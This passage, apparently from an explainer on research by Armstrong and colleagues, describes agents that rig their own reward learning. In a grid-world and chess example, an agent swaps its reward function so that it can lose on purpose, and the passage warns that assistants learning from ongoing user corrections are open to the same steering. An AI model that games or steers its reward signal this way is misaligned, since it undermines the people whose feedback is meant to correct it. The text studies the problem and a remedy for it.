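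Min–max normalisation would remove the incentive in the original example, since both careers would then be worth 1 point, but it does not work in general. In another example from the paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent's reward is 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. Both functions already run from 0 to 1, and the process is unriggable because the coin is fair. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

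A more reliable remedy, from Armstrong and colleagues, is to define the correct reward function as the one the agent *would have* learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because the agent's actions can't change what it would have learned under that policy. When the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the corrected agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9 points. The ordinary agent earned 9.5 because it first walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict.

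The evidence for steering consists of proofs and grid-world experiments. If the developer fits the reward model only once, before training the policy, the policy cannot affect it. The risk arises when feedback continues while the system acts. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An assistant that keeps learning from its user's corrections fits that description.
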